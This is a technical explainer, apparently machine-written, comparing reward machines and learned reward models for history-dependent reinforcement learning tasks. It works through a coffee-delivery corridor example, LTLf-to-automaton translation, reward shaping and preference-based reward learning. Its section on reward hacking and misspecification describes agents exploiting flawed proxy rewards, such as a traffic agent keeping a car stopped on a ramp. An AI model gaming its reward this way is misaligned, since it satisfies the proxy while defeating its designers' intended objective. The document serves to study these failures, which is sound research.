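# Specifying and Inferring Agent Objectives as Automata Compared with Learned Reward Models

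## What makes a task depend on history, and what are the two ways to write its objective?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and learns by trial and error to make its total reward as large as it can. As Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Machines*, someone has to program the rule that assigns rewards, even when the agent is a robot in a real building. That rule is the agent's objective, or at least the objective its designers managed to state. For some tasks the rule is simple because each action is good or bad on its own. For others, whether an action deserves reward depends on what happened before it. For these tasks, designers can either write the objective as a small finite-state machine that tracks which events have happened so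 far, or fit a neural network to human judgements of behaviour and use it to assign rewards.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability p(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The discounted return of an episode is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so later rewards count for less. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

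In a Markov model, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. A reward is Markovian if it likewise depends only on the latest step, so the reward function takes a state, an action and the next state, and returns a number r(s, a, s′). A non-Markovian reward also depends on earlier history. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) defines both the reward function and the policy as functions of the whole sequence of states so far.

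Everyday tasks can depend on history. Thiébaux and colleagues describe a care robot that should earn reward for making sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours, or for visiting all the rooms of a ward in a given order. Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, mention the emergency shutdown of a nuclear power plant, where operators must follow a specific sequence, and legal procedures that require documents in a particular order. They suggest that most tasks in practice may be non-Markovian, which is plausible, though they offer no count.

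### A corridor with coffee

Suppose an agent starts in the middle cell (S) of a three-cell corridor, with coffee (C) in the left cell and an office (O) in the right. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it moves into an end wall. It earns 1 for reaching the office after fetching coffee, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other step. This is a simplified version of the office gridworld that Toro Icarte and colleagues use.

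Talking about "fetching coffee" takes a little vocabulary. An event is a named true-or-false fact about a step, such as "coffee picked up"; most papers call it a proposition. A labelling function is the rule or detector that takes a step and returns the set of events that hold at it. In the corridor it returns {coffee} for any step that ends in C, {office} for any step that ends in O, and the empty set for a step that ends in S. The sequence of these sets over an episode is the trace. Here are two episodes:

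| Moves | Trace | Last step | Reward for last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | {office} | from S, right, to O | 0 |
| left, right, right | {coffee}, { }, {office} | from S, right, to O | 1 |

The last step, from S to O, is identical in both. A Markovian reward function over cells can assign that step only one reward, but the task needs two, depending on whether C came first.

The policy has the same problem. If it looks only at the current cell, it has to treat S the same way before and after the agent gets coffee. If it always goes left at S, the agent moves back and forth between S and C forever, and if it always goes right, the agent never gets coffee. The policy can also randomise. Suppose it goes left at S with probability x and always heads back towards S from either end. Its expected return is then γ²x(1 − x) / (1 − γ² + γ⁴x(1 − x)), which is largest at x = ½, so the best policy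 without memory goes left or right at S with equal probability. With γ = 0.9, that policy's expected return is about 0.57, whereas walking left, right, right yields γ² = 0.81.

The agent lacks one bit of information, whether it has fetched the coffee yet. If each state records this bit as well as the cell, there are six states, of which the agent can reach five, and the reward over them is Markovian. Thiébaux and colleagues give the same remedy for a reward that an agent should get only the first time it achieves some goal. Whether a task is non-Markovian therefore depends on how its states are described. If the designer had included "carrying coffee" among the state features from the beginning, the reward would have been Markovian.

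History dependence is a separate difficulty from partial observability. The corridor agent always sees which cell it is in, and it could remember the coffee if its policy had memory. Under partial observability, the agent's observations do not reveal the full state, for example because the coffee machine is sometimes empty and the agent cannot see into the cup. Remembered history is then only evidence about the state, and the agent has to work with a belief, a probability distribution over what it cannot see. The two difficulties do occur together in practice, and Rens and Raskin list missing features and partly observable states among the reasons for using history-dependent rewards.

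### Writing the objective as an automaton

One bit is easy to add by hand. *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1997) gives a harder case, in which an agent is rewarded for achieving a goal within k steps of a request. The state then has to record how long ago the request came, and a designer with a dozen such rules has many of these records to define correctly. Thiébaux and colleagues add that the size of the enlarged process affects how well many solution methods work, so a careless designer may both get the rewards wrong and make the process harder to solve.

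Planning researchers automated the bookkeeping in the 1990s. A designer writes the behaviour to reward as a formula in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "previously", "since" and "at some time in the past" to ordinary true-or-false logic. The corridor task becomes "office now, and coffee at some time in the past". A program then works out what the state must record to determine whether the formula is true at every step, and builds an ordinary Markov decision process from the result. Bacchus and colleagues published a first version in 1996 that listed every state of the enlarged process and could find the smallest process that worked. The 1997 version dropped the search for the smallest process and instead added true-or-false variables that track parts of the formula. This avoided listing the states, whose number grows exponentially with the number of variables.

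These planners were given the transition probabilities of the environment. A reinforcement learning agent usually is not, and until fairly recently it was not given its reward function either. It could only observe the reward for the step it had just taken. In *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) saw no good reason to hide the reward function from the agent, since a person had written it. They proposed showing it to the agent as a reward machine.

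A finite automaton has a finite set of states, a start state, and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next input. A reward machine is a finite automaton that takes events as inputs and also outputs a reward at each step or, in the general version, a whole reward function for that step. Its current state, called the machine state, summarizes the history that matters for reward. Coffee delivery needs two working states, "no coffee yet" and "has coffee", and an agent that can read the machine has this two-stage structure available before its first step.

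An algorithm can produce the automaton in place of a human designer. Rens and Raskin use one that learns it by querying the reward that follows various sequences of observations; the "reward models" in their title are automata. *RM-VLM* (2026) describes a system that builds reward machines from task descriptions in plain language. However the automaton is produced, its rewards can be no better than the labelling function that supplies its inputs. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) argues that without a suitable labelling function, the usual kind of reward machine cannot represent even Markovian tasks. The function is trivial in the corridor, but in a real office someone has to build a detector for "coffee picked up", and a detector that fires at an empty cup will send the machine into the wrong state.

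### Fitting the objective to judgements

The other approach is to learn a reward model, a function, usually a neural network, that engineers fit to human judgements or demonstrations and then use to score behaviour. It relies on the fact that people can often recognise good behaviour without being able to write down a rule for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common recipe for language models. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Engineers train the network to score the preferred response higher, then train the agent to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) credits the method to Paul Christiano and colleagues, who in 2017 trained agents for Atari games and simulated robots from pairwise preferences. It says that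 Long Ouyang and colleagues scaled the method up to language models in 2022 with InstructGPT.

For the corridor, a person would watch recordings of two episodes and choose the one in which coffee reaches the office. After enough such choices, the network should score deliveries above empty-handed arrivals. The main attraction of this approach is that nobody has to name an event or build a detector. However, it produces a network that maps behaviour to a number rather than a diagram people can read. A network that sees only the latest step between cells also has the same conflict as any other Markovian reward, however many parameters it has.

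The abbreviation "RM" stands for "reward machine" in the automata literature and "reward model" in the literature on learned rewards.

### Reward hacking and misspecification

Either kind of objective can be wrong, and an agent that optimises a wrong objective may do well by the stated reward while it does badly by the intended one. That is reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), gave the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected return of policy π under two reward functions R₁ and R₂, in a fixed environment. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies Π, if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

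J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, some change of policy raises the reward under one function and lowers it under the other. If one function is the true reward and the other is the proxy that the agent actually optimises, the definition determines whether improving the proxy reward could ever lower the true reward.

Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable with respect to the owner's preferences, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is also incomplete. It is not hackable, however, because it never reverses the owner's ranking, at least while the robot's policy is just a fixed choice of which rooms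 to clean.

The corridor has a hackable pair too. Suppose a designer forgets about the coffee and writes a proxy that pays 1 for every step that ends in O. An agent that walks right and then keeps pushing against the end wall collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 from the proxy and nothing from the true reward. An agent that delivers the coffee gets 0.81 from each, because the episode ends there. The proxy prefers the loiterer by a wide margin. (Skalse and colleagues treat only finite decision processes with Markovian rewards, so strictly the comparison has to be made over the pairs of cell and coffee bit, where both rewards are Markovian.)

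This definition is strict because a proxy counts as hackable whenever a bad pair of policies exists, even if training would never lead from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They also prove that practically every useful proxy is hackable once Π contains every stochastic policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider that too restrictive and instead define reward hacking relative to a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving that the designer had in mind. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the steps the base policy takes. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. The forgetful proxy in the corridor also leads to reward hacking under this definition. If the base policy is to fetch the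 coffee and then deliver it, the proxy and the true reward agree on every step, so a designer who tests the proxy against that behaviour will see nothing wrong. Optimising the proxy still takes the true return from 0.81 to 0. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in all five environments they tried; in a traffic simulator, the true reward fell from about −2,300 under the base policy to about −57,000.

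Misspecification is any difference between the stated objective and the true one, or between the assumptions used to infer an objective and the facts. It is broader than reward hacking, which also requires an agent that finds and exploits the difference. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction but defines misspecification somewhat more narrowly. In that paper, a reward is misspecified when it fails to preserve the true order of preference among outputs, and hacking begins when optimisation shifts the agent towards outputs that exploit this failure.

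*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) shows how far a written reward can diverge from the true objective. It tested nine deliberately misspecified rewards in four environments: a traffic simulator, a simulated epidemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Some weighted the right considerations wrongly, some measured the wrong quantity, and one measured the right kind of quantity over too small an area. Only five of the nine led to a drop in true reward, and the outcome could depend on the agent. One of the traffic rewards favored high average speed, although the true aim was short journeys. Agents with small networks learned to merge a car onto the highway with little disturbance to the traffic, but agents with larger networks learned to keep the car stopped on the ramp so that the other cars could keep moving.

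## How does a reward machine work, and how is an agent trained on one?

The formal definition of a reward machine is short. Toro Icarte and colleagues start from a set P of events and define a simple reward machine as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩, where

- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the one in which every episode starts;
- F is a set of terminal states, separate from U, which end the episode (F is empty for tasks that never end);
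- δᵤ, the transition function, takes the current machine state and the set of events that hold at the latest step, and returns the next machine state;
- δᵣ, the reward function, takes the same two inputs and returns a number.

In the general version, δᵣ depends only on the machine state and returns a reward function r(s, a, s′), which applies while the machine is in that state. Rewards can then depend on details that no event records, such as how much force a robot applies at its joints. Definitions vary slightly. For example, *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) adds a rejecting state for failed episodes and makes the reward depend on the machine states before and after the step.

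For the corridor, the diagram has two circles and an end point. The circles are u₀, "no coffee yet", and u₁, "has coffee". An arrow runs from u₀ to u₁ for any step at which the coffee event holds, with reward 0. Another runs from u₁ to the end point, "done", for any step at which the office event holds, with reward 1. Every other step loops back to the circle it started from and pays 0. Here is an agent that wanders into the office too early:

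| Move | Cell reached | Events | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | O | {office} | u₀ | 0 |
| left | S | { } | u₀ | 0 |
| left | C | {coffee} | u₁ | 0 |
| right | S | { } | u₁ | 0 |
| right | O | {office} | done | 1 |

The labelling function L(s, a, s′) produces the events. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* proposes machines that replace this function with symbolic formulas on the transitions, which test the raw observation. In the paper's experiments, these machines performed as well as existing reward machine methods. Both kinds of machine need correct outputs from the labelling function or the formulas, and noisy sensors sometimes make those outputs wrong.

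### The product process

The agent can use the machine's memory if the machine runs alongside the environment and the agent sees the state of both. The state becomes a pair ⟨s, u⟩ of environment state and machine state. If action a takes the environment from s to s′, the machine moves to u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)). So the probability of going from ⟨s, u⟩ to ⟨s′, u′⟩ is p(s′ | s, a), the probability of reaching s′ with any other machine state is zero, and the reward is δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)). The result, called the product process, is an ordinary Markov decision process because its rewards and transitions depend only on the current pair and the action. Any policy earns the same expected return in it as in the original task.

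One of the corridor's five reachable pairs, ⟨O, done⟩, ends the episode. Write V(s, u) for the highest return available from a pair. Because every move in the corridor has a certain outcome, V(s, u) is the largest value, over the two actions, of the immediate reward plus γ times the V of the next pair. With γ = 0.9, working backwards from the delivery gives

V(S, u₁) = 1
V(C, u₁) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
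V(S, u₀) = 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81
V(O, u₀) = 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729

The value at the start, 0.81, is what walking left, right, right earns, so no policy can do better than that.

A reinforcement learning agent must learn these values from experience. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves that estimate towards r + γ max q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next action a′. If the table of estimates has one row per cell, the entry for "right from S" gets a target of 1 when the agent is carrying coffee and a lower one when it is not. The estimate ends up as a mixture of the two that depends on how often the agent is carrying coffee, which itself depends on the agent's estimates.

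With one row per pair, the conflict disappears. The entry for going right from ⟨S, u₁⟩ settles at 1, and the entry for going right from ⟨S, u₀⟩ settles at 0.9 × 0.729, or about 0.66. Going left from ⟨S, u₀⟩ is worth 0.81, so the agent goes left. The product of the environment and the reward machine is a finite Markov decision process, so Q-learning converges to an optimal policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Other reinforcement learning algorithms can be trained on the product in the same way.

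### Learning about every machine state at once

Learning on the product only requires the agent to know which state the machine is in. If it also knows the rules δᵤ and δᵣ, it can learn more from each step. Suppose the agent walks from S to O without coffee and gets nothing. Under the machine's rules, the same step from u₁ would have earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. The agent can update its estimate for ⟨S, u₁⟩ as if that had happened. Toro Icarte and colleagues do this after every step for every machine state, and call the results counterfactual experiences.

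The wandering episode in the table shows the effect. Assume that all estimates start at zero and that each update completely replaces the old estimate, which is safe here because nothing in the corridor is random. With plain Q-learning on the product, the agent learns nothing until the final move, when the entry for going right from ⟨S, u₁⟩ becomes 1. In the second episode it can learn that going right from ⟨C, u₁⟩ is worth 0.9, but the estimate for going left from the start can't reach 0.81 until the third. With counterfactual updates, the agent's first move teaches it the value of delivering the coffee, before it has touched the coffee. It also learns the 0.9 by the end of the first episode, and it learns the 0.81 the first time it goes left in the second.

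The method needs a learning algorithm that can use experience from behaviour other than the agent's own current policy, as Q-learning can. It keeps the guarantee of convergence, because the machine state has no influence on where the agent lands. A step from s to s′ is just as likely in u₁ as in u₀, so the invented experiences occur with the right probabilities. (If a full cup slowed the robot down and the environment state left this out, they would be wrong. But then the environment would not be Markovian to begin with.)

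The original 2018 version kept a separate table or neural network for each machine state. Keeping the tables separate makes no difference, but the newer version replaces the separate networks with a single one for all machine states, which is much easier to program but has to be larger. In one comparison, the single network needed three layers of 1,024 units to match a set of networks that each had six layers of 64 units.

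### Splitting the task into subtasks

The agent can also divide the task by learning a separate policy for each transition between two machine states. Each policy is trained only to bring about its own transition, with a bonus for succeeding and optionally a penalty for triggering a different one. A higher-level policy then picks which transition to aim for next. If the task is to deliver both coffee and mail, the low-level policies include "get coffee first", "get mail first" and "take both to the office", and the higher-level policy can start with whichever of coffee and mail is closer.

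This tends to produce decent behaviour quickly, but each low-level policy optimises only its own step. The full office gridworld has more than one place to get coffee, and the coffee policy heads for the nearest, even if another is a little further away but much closer to the office. So the agent can settle on a suboptimal policy, however long it trains.

### Shaping the reward

The remaining method adds small rewards along the way. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and replace the reward r with

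r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping never changes which policies are optimal, because the added terms cancel. Each step adds γΦ of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts Φ of that same state, discounted by one more factor of γ. If terminal states have potential zero, only −Φ(start) remains over an episode, so every policy's return from a given start changes by the same amount.

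Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potential from the machine itself. They treat the machine as a decision process in which the agent can make any events happen, compute the best return v*(u) from each machine state, and set Φ = −v*(u). For the corridor, v* is 0.9 in u₀ and 1 in u₁, so the potentials are −0.9 and −1, with 0 for "done". A step that leaves the machine in u₀ now gives a reward of 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09, and one that leaves it in u₁ gives 0.1. Picking up the coffee gives 0 and delivering it gives 2. The best policy's return is 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 2 = 1.71. An agent that never fetches the coffee receives 0.09 at every step forever, for a discounted return of 0.9. Both returns are 0.9 higher than before.

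The incentive is small, since having the coffee raises the reward for an idle step only from 0.09 to 0.1. The potential also doesn't depend on the environment, so the agent gets no extra reward for walking towards the coffee. If a machine has a terminal state for failure, the same formula rewards the agent for entering it.

### How much the machine helps

The experiments compare these methods with plain learning on the product. The baseline agent already has the machine state as memory, so any improvement over it comes from knowing the machine's rules.

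In the office gridworld, the agent alternated among four tasks: delivering coffee, delivering mail, delivering both, and patrolling four locations, all without stepping on any decorations. Across 60 runs, agents with counterfactual updates soon found optimal policies, well ahead of the baseline. Agents that learned subtasks were quicker at first but levelled off below the optimum. When the agent had only the coffee-and-mail task to learn, the counterfactual method's lead over the baseline shrank. This makes sense because, with several tasks, the agent can also use each step to learn about the tasks it is not currently doing.

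A harder test used a Minecraft-like grid with ten tasks that involve gathering materials and using them in a partly fixed order, such as getting iron and wood and then using a factory to make a bridge. Across ten random maps with six trials each, the lead over the baseline was much larger. In a continuous world of bouncing coloured balls, where the agent has to touch certain colours in order, counterfactual updates again led to the best policies, though with only two trials on each of ten maps. Shaping, which had helped the baseline and the counterfactual method in the office, made every method worse in the ball world when one network had to learn all ten tasks.

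In one task, a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints earned a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points, minus a small penalty for force, within a limit of 1,000 steps. Averaged over 20 runs, it completed about nine laps with counterfactual updates and about six with subtasks. The subtask agent ran at full speed to each end and overshot, while the counterfactual agent learned to brake before turning. The baseline did no better than random after 30 million steps.

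Toro Icarte and colleagues then designed a second task to favor subtasks over counterfactual updates. The agent had to reach a distant point by passing a chain of markers, with a large reward only at the end. Knowing what a step would have earned from another machine state helps little when the step would usually have earned nothing there either. The subtask agent reached the end in under 90 steps, while the counterfactual agent was unreliable and needed 120 in some runs.

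These gains are in the number of steps the agent needs. Computing time is another matter, because the agent makes an update for every machine state, or for every arrow, at each step:

| Setting | Baseline | Counterfactual updates | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
| Minecraft-like grid, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
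| Coloured balls, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
| Cheetah, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |

Even the nearly fortyfold increase in the Minecraft-like grid might be worthwhile on a real robot, where each step takes time and wears out parts, but it is less obviously so in a fast simulator. All of these tasks were simulated, with event detectors that never failed and machines that the researchers had written to match the task exactly. The experiments therefore show how much a correct machine helps, but not how easy it is to get one.

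### From a formula to a machine

Building a reward machine by hand gets tedious as tasks grow. In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) suggest letting designers specify tasks in whichever formal language suits them and translating the specifications into reward machines, so that the same learning algorithms work for all of them.

A common choice is linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf), whose operators describe the current and later steps of a trace. "Next p" means there is a following step and p holds there. "Eventually p" means p holds now or at some later step, "always p" means p holds from now to the end, and "p until q" means q holds at some point and p holds at every step before that. Camacho and colleagues write "stay in the shed at night" as always (night implies in shed). Making a bridge becomes eventually (wood and eventually factory) and eventually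 (iron and eventually factory), which allows the agent to get wood and iron in either order.

The corridor task is eventually (coffee and next eventually office). Call this whole formula A, and call its last part, "eventually office", B. Both can be split into what has to hold now and what can wait:

- A holds if coffee holds now and B holds from the next step on, or if A holds from the next step on.
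- B holds if office holds now, or if B holds from the next step on.

In *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi turn splits like these into a nondeterministic automaton, which can have several possible next states for the same input. Each state is a set of formulas that the rest of the trace must satisfy. The automaton starts in {A}. At a step with coffee, it can move to {B} or stay in {A}, and at any other step it stays. At a step with office, it can move from {B} to the empty set, where nothing remains to be satisfied, or stay in {B}. The automaton accepts a trace if some series of choices ends in the empty set.

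A reward machine has to have one definite next state, so the last stage, called determinization, keeps a list of all the states the automaton could be in. Before any coffee, the list is just {A}. Once coffee has occurred, it is {A} and {B}. After a later visit to the office it also includes the empty set, and it stays that way whatever happens next. These three lists are u₀, u₁ and "done". (Without the "next" in the formula, a single step with both coffee and office would have been enough.)

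The last step is to assign the rewards. In *Lecture 2* of a course on the subject, Alechina and Logan give the usual scheme, in which ordinary transitions earn 0, entering an accepting terminal state earns a positive number such as 1, and entering a rejecting terminal state earns a negative number, which can even be −∞. They add that an optimal policy for such a machine is guaranteed to satisfy the formula if that is possible.

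That claim seems too strong when actions can fail and later rewards are discounted. Suppose a safe route always delivers the coffee on the tenth move, while a shortcut delivers it on the second move half the time and otherwise leaves the agent stuck. With γ = 0.9, the expected return is about 0.39 for the safe route and 0.45 for the shortcut. The optimal policy therefore takes the shortcut and fails half the time, even though the safe route always succeeds. Getting stuck doesn't violate "eventually office", so the machine never enters a rejecting state or issues the penalty.

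### Why the automaton can be enormous

Translating a formula into a deterministic automaton can increase its size exponentially in each of two steps. A formula with n parts has up to 2ⁿ sets of parts, each of which may become a state of a nondeterministic automaton. Determinization then works with sets of those states, so the final automaton can have around 2 to the power 2ⁿ states, which is "doubly exponential" in n.

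Some short formulas do need automata of that kind. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (Bansal, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes one about binary codes. Each trace is a sequence of n-digit codes with separators between them and a special marker at some point. The formula requires that if the trace ends with a code, the same code also appeared before the marker. The formula stays short, growing roughly with n², because it only has to compare two codes digit by digit.

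Checking this formula is harder for an automaton, because it cannot reread earlier parts of the trace. When the marker occurs, the automaton's state must record exactly which codes have appeared, since any code might turn out to be the last. There are 2ⁿ possible codes, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible records, and each needs its own state. With five-digit codes, that is 32 codes and over 4 billion states. Bansal and colleagues use the formula to prove a result about infinite runs, but the same count applies to finite traces.

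Realistic tasks usually produce automata much smaller than the worst case. *Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications*, a 2019 paper on synthesis from LTLf, cites tests by Tabakov, Rozier and Vardi in which the smallest deterministic automata were often orders of magnitude smaller than the nondeterministic ones that existing tools built. A large machine also makes training harder. One with 1,000 states can multiply the number of states in the product by 1,000, and training with counterfactual updates would then take 1,000 updates per step.

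Designers can also write about the past, as planning researchers did in the 1990s with "office now, and coffee at some time in the past". De Giacomo, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives*, a paper mainly about objectives over infinite time, that the purely past-looking logic expresses exactly the same properties as LTLf, but its translation to a deterministic automaton is only singly exponential. However, the binary-code property needs the same huge automaton in either language, so its past-looking version must be exponentially longer than the LTLf formula. The past-looking logic therefore saves work only when it can express the property in a short formula.

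### Graded rewards

A reward machine built the usual way gives no reward until the whole formula is true, so an agent that has never completed the task may have nothing to learn from. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a degree of satisfaction between 0 and 1. Their labelling function returns a number for each event. "Not p" has the value 1 minus the value of p, "p and q" takes the smaller of the two values, and "p or q" takes the larger. "Eventually p" takes the highest value of p along the trace, and "always p" takes the lowest. The resulting monitor is an automaton with registers, which store numbers such as the lowest value so far, and it gives a graded reward at every step.

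One of their examples is a cart with a pole balanced on it. The event "balanced" has the value (0.209 − |angle|) / 0.209 while the pole is within 0.209 radians (about 12 degrees) of upright, and 0 beyond that. At 0.05 radians, the value is 0.76. If the pole tilts to 0.15 radians, it drops to 0.28, and the value of "always balanced" cannot rise above 0.28 for the rest of the episode. A yes-or-no monitor would count both angles as balanced. If the agent breaks a safety condition such as this one, all reward for the rest of the episode is replaced with zero or a fixed penalty.

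Adalat and Belardinelli state that the monitor's size grows linearly with the formula and that its output always equals the formula's value. These claims cannot both hold for every formula. If every event is either true or false, the registers hold only 0 or 1, so a monitor with n registers has at most 2ⁿ combinations of register values for each of its states. The monitor is then an ordinary automaton of singly exponential size, which is too small for the binary codes.

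The update rules, at least as printed, seem to handle the order of events incorrectly. The example formula contains the part "a and eventually b", and the rule for it combines the current value of a with the highest value of b so far. If a is coffee and b is office, the register for this part stays at 0 when the agent fetches the coffee and then delivers it, but reaches 1 when the agent visits the office first. This is a serious flaw for history-dependent tasks.

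Their experiments measured how much of each task the agent completed, averaged over the whole of training, in 12 standard environments. These are five of them:

| Environment | Handwritten reward | Yes-or-no monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Lunar Lander | 57.5% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
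| Frozen Lake (cross a small grid) | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |

The graded monitor beat the yes-or-no monitor in 11 of the 12, sometimes by very little, and beat the handwritten reward in three. It did worse than the yes-or-no monitor on Frozen Lake, contrary to the claim that it always does at least as well. Adalat and Belardinelli explain that on small grids, simple distance measures ignore obstacles and can draw the agent towards dead ends. The scoring may also favour the graded monitor somewhat, because task completion for the cart and pole is the average of the same balance and position values that the graded monitor rewards.

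Acrobot is still convincing evidence for graded monitors, since the yes-or-no monitor gave the agent almost no useful feedback and the graded one did nearly as well as the handwritten reward. But someone has to find a good measure of progress for each event, and a poor measure, unlike potential-based shaping, can change which policy is best.

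## How does a learned reward model handle a task that depends on history?

A reward machine tracks history because someone built it to. A learned reward model has only the memory its network architecture provides, and the standard architecture for control tasks has no memory.

### From comparisons to rewards

Engineers usually fit a reward model to comparisons, though they can also infer rewards from demonstrations through inverse reinforcement learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent and asked which they preferred. People could also call the two equally good or decline to compare them.

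To learn from the answers, Christiano and colleagues needed a formula that links rewards to choices. They used the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let r̂(s, a) be the network's reward for taking action a in state s, and let R̂(σ) be the sum of these rewards over a clip σ. The probability that a person prefers clip σ₁ to clip σ₂ is then

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = exp R̂(σ₁) / (exp R̂(σ₁) + exp R̂(σ₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R̂(σ₂) − R̂(σ₁))).

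The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. It is 0.5 if the totals are equal and 0.88 if σ₁'s total is higher by 2. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how likely each is to win.

The loss for a comparison is −ln of the probability that the formula assigns to the person's actual choice. If the total predicted reward for σ₁ is 2 higher than for σ₂, the loss is 0.13 if the person chose σ₁ and 2.13 if the person chose σ₂. Training adjusts the network to minimize the total loss over all comparisons, and the agent then learns from r̂ as if it were an ordinary reward. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to write a reward for by hand.

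This recipe assumes that the reward for each step doesn't depend on earlier steps, and that a clip's score is the sum of its steps' rewards. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that most work makes the same assumption. Christiano and colleagues relaxed it slightly for Atari games by giving the network the last four frames, and they suggested in a footnote that a recurrent network could handle rewards that depend on everything the agent has observed.

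### Two walks with the same steps

The corridor from the first section shows what goes wrong. Let the recording run for one more move after the delivery, and compare two walks:

- S-C-S-O-S: the agent fetches the coffee, takes it to the office and walks back.
- S-O-S-C-S: the agent visits the office empty-handed, then fetches the coffee and stops in the middle.

Anyone who wants coffee in the office prefers the first walk. But both walks contain the same four moves (S to C, C to S, S to O and O to S) in a different order. A Markovian model assigns each move the same reward wherever it occurs, so the walks have equal total reward and the predicted probability is 0.5. The loss on this pair is ln 2, about 0.693, and neither a larger network nor more comparisons can reduce it.

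This failure is easy to miss in the overall accuracy. If 5% of the comparisons are of this kind, a model that guesses on these ties and gets all the others right is still about 97.5% accurate.

Christiano and colleagues note that leaving out discounting amounts to treating people as indifferent to when things happen within a clip, and that discounting would also be reasonable. Discounting would break the tie but would not fix the model. Let x be the discounted reward for a trip from S to the coffee and back, and y the same for a trip to the office. The first walk scores x + γ²y and the second scores y + γ²x, so the model ranks them correctly only if x is greater than y. But an agent that fetches coffee twice and never goes to the office scores x + γ²x, which is higher than the first walk's score whenever x is greater than y. A discounted Markovian model that ranks the two walks correctly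 must therefore also rank fetching coffee twice above delivering it.

Adding the coffee bit to the network's input would solve the problem, but someone would have to notice that the coffee matters and build a detector for it. Otherwise, the network has to learn what to remember.

### Learning a hidden state

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, added a hidden state h, a vector of numbers that the model updates at every step:

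hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ), with reward R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁).

Training has to find both the update rule δ and the reward function R. The recurrent network used was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), whose learned gates control how much of the old vector to keep and how much new information to add.

They tried three versions. The first reads the whole trajectory and predicts its total reward from the final hidden state. The reward for a step is the change in that prediction from the previous step. The second outputs a reward at every step and adds them up. The third does the same but also passes the current state and action directly to the layers that compute the reward, so the hidden state only has to store what came earlier.

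One of their five tasks, Key, is close to the coffee task. An agent in a two-dimensional room earns reward in a treasure zone only if it has already visited a key zone, and the state contains only its position. These are the mean squared errors on test trajectories:

| Model | Error in total reward | Error in reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian network | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| LSTM, predicts the total | 0.360 | 0.010 |
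| LSTM, predicts each step | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| LSTM, predicts each step, with direct input | 0.391 | 0.001 |

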